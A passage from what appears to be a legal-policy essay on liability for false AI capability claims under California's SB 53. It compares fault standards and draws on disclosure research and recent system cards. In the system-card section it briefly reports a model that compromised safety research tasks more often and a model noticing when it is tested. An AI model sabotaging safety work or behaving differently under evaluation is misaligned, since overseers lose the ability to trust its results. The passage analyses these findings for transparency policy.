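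Under a pure no-fault rule, liability for the example report depends only on whether the sentence was false or misleading and whether the error was material. Under a substantiation rule, it also depends on what evidence the developer held before publishing.

| Author | No-fault rule for false or misleading claims | Substantiation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the 5 out of 20 | Liable | Liable |
| Was warned | Liable | Liable |
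| Never asked | Liable | Liable |
| Was careful | Depends on what "capability" means | Not liable |

The first three authors published a materially false claim that the company's own evidence did not support. Under a no-fault rule, it does not matter which employees knew about the 5, so the rule avoids the difficult question of whether a company knows everything its employees know.

The careful author's case is harder. The sentence was true if "capability" covers only what known methods could bring out, but consumer law would consider how a reasonable customer understood it. A hospital's security manager deciding whether to postpone an upgrade by a year would probably read it as a fact about the model that would hold for at least that year. If so, the sentence was false from the start, and the developer is liable even though it tested the model as well as anyone could.

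An order to add "in our tests" to the system card, with a note about the new technique, would be easy to defend, but a $1 million fine would be much harder to justify. The threat of a fine could not have made the developer test any better, since the technique did not exist yet. It might have led the developer to word its claim more modestly, which is what supporters want, but a clear rule on wording could do that with less burden. The careful developer would also receive the same verdict as one that never asked whether its claim was true, and outsiders might not notice the difference. A court could set a lower penalty for the careful developer, but it would then have to examine how careful the developer had been, and the no-fault rule would lose much of its simplicity.

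### Whether substantiation is a duty of care

In practice, the substantiation rule comes close to requiring reasonable care, although it is often grouped with no-fault liability because an advertiser's honest belief is no defence. The Pfizer factors compare the cost of getting evidence with the consequences of being wrong, as Judge Hand's test for negligence does. In the example report, the author could have got the missing evidence by sending one message, and the possible consequence was a serious cyberattack. Both tests therefore count against the author who never asked, but they would protect a careful one. The factor about what experts consider reasonable also raises again the objection that evaluators have no agreed standard.

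However, the two rules give different results when a badly supported claim happens to be true. Suppose the author never asked and the other team's score was also 0. Nothing would contradict the sentence, so a customer would have no claim for negligent misrepresentation. The FTC could still object if 20 tasks with basic tools were too little evidence for a flat denial. This is an advantage for dangerous capabilities, because the agency can act when a claim lacks adequate support, without waiting for someone to show that the model can carry out an attack.

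The rules also differ when a developer tests carefully but still has weak evidence. If only ten suitable tasks existed and the model failed all of them, the developer could not substantiate a claim that the model is below the 20% threshold, because ten failures are too few to show that. It could substantiate the statement that the model completed none of ten tasks.

The state AI laws do not separately require developers to have evidence for their claims, so an attorney general would have to show that the claim itself was false or misleading. But an unqualified claim that a model cannot do something harmful implies that someone seriously tested it. If nobody did, the claim is a half-truth even if the model really is harmless, and the developer would struggle to defend it as reasonable under the good-faith exception.

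## Whether wider liability makes developers disclose less

A rule that punishes careless or innocent errors could make evaluation reports more accurate by giving developers more reason to check their claims. It could also lead them to run fewer tests, publish fewer results, or add so many caveats that readers learn very little. Both effects could occur at once, and which is larger probably depends on whether the law lets developers say nothing.

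### The incentive to stay silent

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to write that its model "does not have this capability". The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the claim is wrong and the chance that the state can prove its case. Widening the standard to cover carelessness raises the chance of proof, because carelessness is easier to show than knowledge.

In a hypothetical case, a confidently worded claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the fine for a false claim is $1 million. If the state could prove knowledge in 5% of cases, the expected penalty under a knowing standard would be $5,000. If it could prove carelessness in 40% of cases, the expected penalty under a negligence standard would be $40,000. A developer that expects the confident wording to bring in an extra $30,000 would use it under the knowing standard but not under the negligence standard.

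The developer could still publish a narrower, accurate claim, but lawyers also worry about investigations that end in the company's favour. If an accurate blog post carries a 1% chance of an inquiry costing $500,000, its expected cost is $5,000, and the company may decide not to publish it.

In online discussion after Newsom signed SB 53, one commenter argued that its ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Others replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and that the law also requires them to publish fairly detailed information about it. The commenter answered, correctly, that the publication requirements do not cover podcasts and blog posts. The ban also covers statements that exaggerate a risk, so a cautious legal department might discourage an executive from giving a sincere warning, even though the good-faith exception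 would protect the warning if it was reasonable.

The incentives are different when a large developer must publish a report:

| Choice | Voluntary blog post | Compulsory report |
|---|---|---|
| Make a confident claim | Possible penalty if it is wrong | Possible penalty if it is wrong |
| Make a narrow, accurate claim | Little risk | Little risk |
| Say nothing | No penalty | Possible penalty, and anyone can see that the report is missing |

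*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead under SB 53, because their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves false. The argument is more convincing about false claims than about summaries that disclose little. A developer can still write a vague summary. It can also conduct fewer assessments, since the states require summaries only of those it conducts under its framework.

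Under a negligence standard, a developer that wants to make a confident claim needs good tests to defend it, but one content with a modest claim needs fewer. A knowing standard gives both less reason to test.

### Evidence from company forecasts

Many American companies voluntarily publish earnings forecasts, and investors may sue when a forecast proves wrong. Congress, the states and the courts have all changed how easily shareholders can sue. Researchers have compared what companies disclosed before and after each change, but their results conflict.

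The 1995 reform that introduced the "strong inference" test also created a safe harbour, a rule that shields certain statements from liability. In MD+DI's *Litigation Reform Opens Door to Freer Investor Information*, a securities lawyer explains that a company is immune for a failed prediction if the company included "meaningful cautionary statements" about why it might fail. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that significantly more of the 523 computer and drug companies they studied issued forecasts after the reform, and that the average number of forecasts rose. Newswise (1998) reports that in an earlier draft, which compared 1994 with 1996, the researchers found no increase in over-optimism.

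Others saw less change. SEC staff reported early on that companies seemed reluctant to disclose significantly more than before. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2002) still thought it unclear whether companies were making full use of the protection. The reform's effect is also hard to separate from that of the technology boom in the same years.

*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) had a stronger design. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder to bring derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Shareholders first had to ask the board to sue, and boards usually refuse because most of their members would be defendants. The states acted in different years, so the researchers could compare companies incorporated in those states with those incorporated elsewhere.

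Companies disclosed more when lawsuits became harder to bring. The number of earnings forecasts rose by about 12% on the study's logarithmic measure, or about 29% in raw numbers. Management's discussion of results in annual reports grew by about 7%, and voluntary filings about company events rose by about 8%. Companies published more bad news and more good news, and their forecasts became more precise. The forecast sample covers 30,873 company-years, but only five states changed their law during the period it spans. The increase was concentrated among companies in industries with unpredictable results. That pattern should worry supporters of wide liability for AI developers, whose test results are also hard to interpret and may look wrong later.

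Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei found the opposite, that companies issued fewer forecasts after it became harder for investors to sue them. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, began requiring investors to allege facts suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) says the researchers matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar ones outside. The two groups had been about equally likely to issue a forecast, but after the ruling the Ninth Circuit companies were about 6% less likely to do so. Three years later they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for the others. They became more likely to issue forecasts again after the Supreme Court set a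 more uniform standard in 2007.

This study is the most relevant because the court changed what investors had to allege about the speaker's state of mind. A standard closer to knowledge led to less disclosure.

In *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues also found that less liability led to less disclosure. They studied the Supreme Court's 2010 *Morrison* decision, which stopped investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in American courts. Lei, Shu and Thomas used the same decision to study voluntary environmental and social reports, which resemble voluntary safety reports more closely than earnings forecasts do. They compared foreign companies that also had shares listed in the United States with those that did not. They found that the companies *Morrison* protected became less likely to publish such reports or pay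 outsiders to check them, and that the reports they did publish became more optimistic (*Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

Being sued may affect a company differently from the threat of a lawsuit. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, examined 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies were less likely to issue forecasts or hold earnings calls. The forecasts they still issued covered shorter periods, gave numbers less often and used wider ranges, although managers had not become worse at forecasting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) reports that companies that had disclosed more were more likely to fare badly once sued, so managers might reasonably conclude that disclosing less is safer.

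Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers’ beliefs*, compared good-news and bad-news forecasts by companies in 654 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2015 with those of similar companies that had not been sued. The sued companies issued fewer forecasts overall after being sued, but the mix changed much more than the total. Before adjusting for other factors, forecasts that raised expectations fell from 0.448 to 0.356 per quarter, or about 21%, while forecasts that lowered expectations rose from 0.495 to 0.635, or about 28%. Managers had good reason to give more warnings, because plaintiffs in 43% of the complaints accused them of giving none, and plaintiffs in the rest said their warnings had been insufficient.

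The conflict may arise partly because the safe harbour reduced the risk of speaking but not of staying silent, while the Ninth Circuit ruling and *Morrison* reduced both. On this account, liability encourages disclosure when people can sue over a missing warning, and discourages it when they can sue only over what a company said. This doesn't fully explain the results of Bourveau and colleagues, because managers could also face derivative suits over information they withheld. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that investors demanded more information once they could no longer sue easily, and disclosure did increase more at companies with many small institutional shareholders.

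For AI developers, a reassuring claim counts as good news and a sign of danger as bad news. If developers responded to wider liability as the companies in Billings and colleagues' sample did, they would make fewer confident claims that a model cannot do something and issue more warnings, which would help most readers. But that response depends on a penalty for silence, which the state laws provide for compulsory reports but not for blog posts.

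The comparison is also loose because a company reports its actual earnings within months of a forecast, while nobody may ever find out whether a claim about a dangerous capability was wrong. The threat of liability may therefore do less to improve the accuracy of developers' claims. It may also discourage disclosure less, since SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, while the median settlement in Billings and colleagues' sample was $9.5 million.

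### System cards since January 2026

Anthropic's system cards have not become shorter since SB 53 took effect. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, has 232 pages (plzai, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*), and the card for Opus 4.8 has 244 (*Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table*, 2026). But these comparisons skip 2025, so much of the growth may have come before the law took effect.

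A model card's length is a poor measure of its detail. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) counted 17 pages in a model card from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, including 8 on frontier risks and half a page on external evaluations. A separate 45-page paper contained more results. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face, so two cards of equal length may cover different subjects.

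Some cards contain new kinds of evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, identifies OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first to report, as part of a standard release, how much it helps to monitor a model's written reasoning.

Developers also still publish bad news, though not always prominently. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a finding by British government testers that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes the company for reporting such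 declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline. That looks more like an attempt to manage readers' impressions than fear of liability, since the card still includes the sevenfold figure.

Transparency scores do not settle whether wider liability makes developers disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition added new criteria and new companies, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes. That edition also came out before SB 53 took effect. No 2026 edition seems to exist yet, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index repeats the 2025 average of 40, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) shows.

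The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-. The other six companies range from D+ to D-. Among the eight companies that also had an overall grade from the previous winter, four grades fell, three stayed the same and one rose. But the overall grade also covers areas such as governance and current harms, so it could fall while a company's reporting improved.

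No developer appears to have publicly cited the false-statement ban as its reason for withholding a result. This is weak evidence that the ban has not led developers to withhold results, because a company is unlikely to announce that it withheld one for legal reasons. Developers do object openly to other disclosure rules. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that xAI sued to block a California law on training data, arguing partly that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

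None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of SB 53. Models became more capable in 2026, which gave developers more to test and report. The July attack on Hugging Face increased public scrutiny, Anthropic prepared to go public, and the EU's power to fine developers took effect in August. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the publication of fuller safety frameworks to both American and European deadlines.

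Researchers could learn more by comparing different subjects within the same cards. If developers had become vaguer about cyberattacks after January 2026 but not about flattery, which SB 53's ban does not cover, liability would be a plausible cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because cyber capabilities changed faster and developers have security reasons for saying less about them.

### Ways to protect honest disclosure

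The most direct way to keep developers from withholding information is to require minimum contents for their disclosures. SB 53's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the Act lets developers decide much of what goes into a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests templates for reports on internally used models, and says the extra cost of each report should be fairly low for companies that already produce model cards.

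Developers can fill a required section with text that tells readers little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* reports that OpenAI responded to California's training-data law with a short document containing sentences such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data". A rule for evaluations should require specific facts, like those in the minimum for a careful report. These should include the important tests a developer did not run, because otherwise the developer could shorten its report by testing less. Requiring minimum contents for reports would not stop developers from disclosing less in podcasts and blog posts.

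Lawmakers could also protect statements in which developers disclose their uncertainty, as the 1995 safe harbour protects predictions. That law would not cover the claim that a model "does not have this capability", because the claim is about the present. An AI version could protect a published estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong, if the developer honestly believed the estimate and explained the evidence. It should not protect statements of plain fact, such as the number of successes, which the developer can check.

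Wider liability could lead developers to attach the same warnings to everything. Billings and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers added cautionary language when the risk of lawsuits rose, but did not remove it when the risk fell. A court should therefore protect only warnings that disclose the developer's actual doubt about the particular claim, as under a recklessness standard.

A developer that discovers a mistake may also hesitate to correct it, because the attorney general would then learn that the original claim was wrong. The law could waive the penalty for an honest error if the developer corrects it within, say, 30 days of discovering it and before an investigation begins. The correction should be as prominent as the original claim.

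Careful authors need this waiver least, because the state laws' good-faith exception already covers reasonable statements. It would matter more to an author who never asked about other teams' results and could otherwise face a penalty for admitting that another team had scored 5 out of 20. But developers might publish careless claims for a launch, profit from the sales, and correct the claims a month later. Limiting the waiver to a developer's first such error would reduce that temptation, and a court could still order the developer to give up any profit from the false claim.
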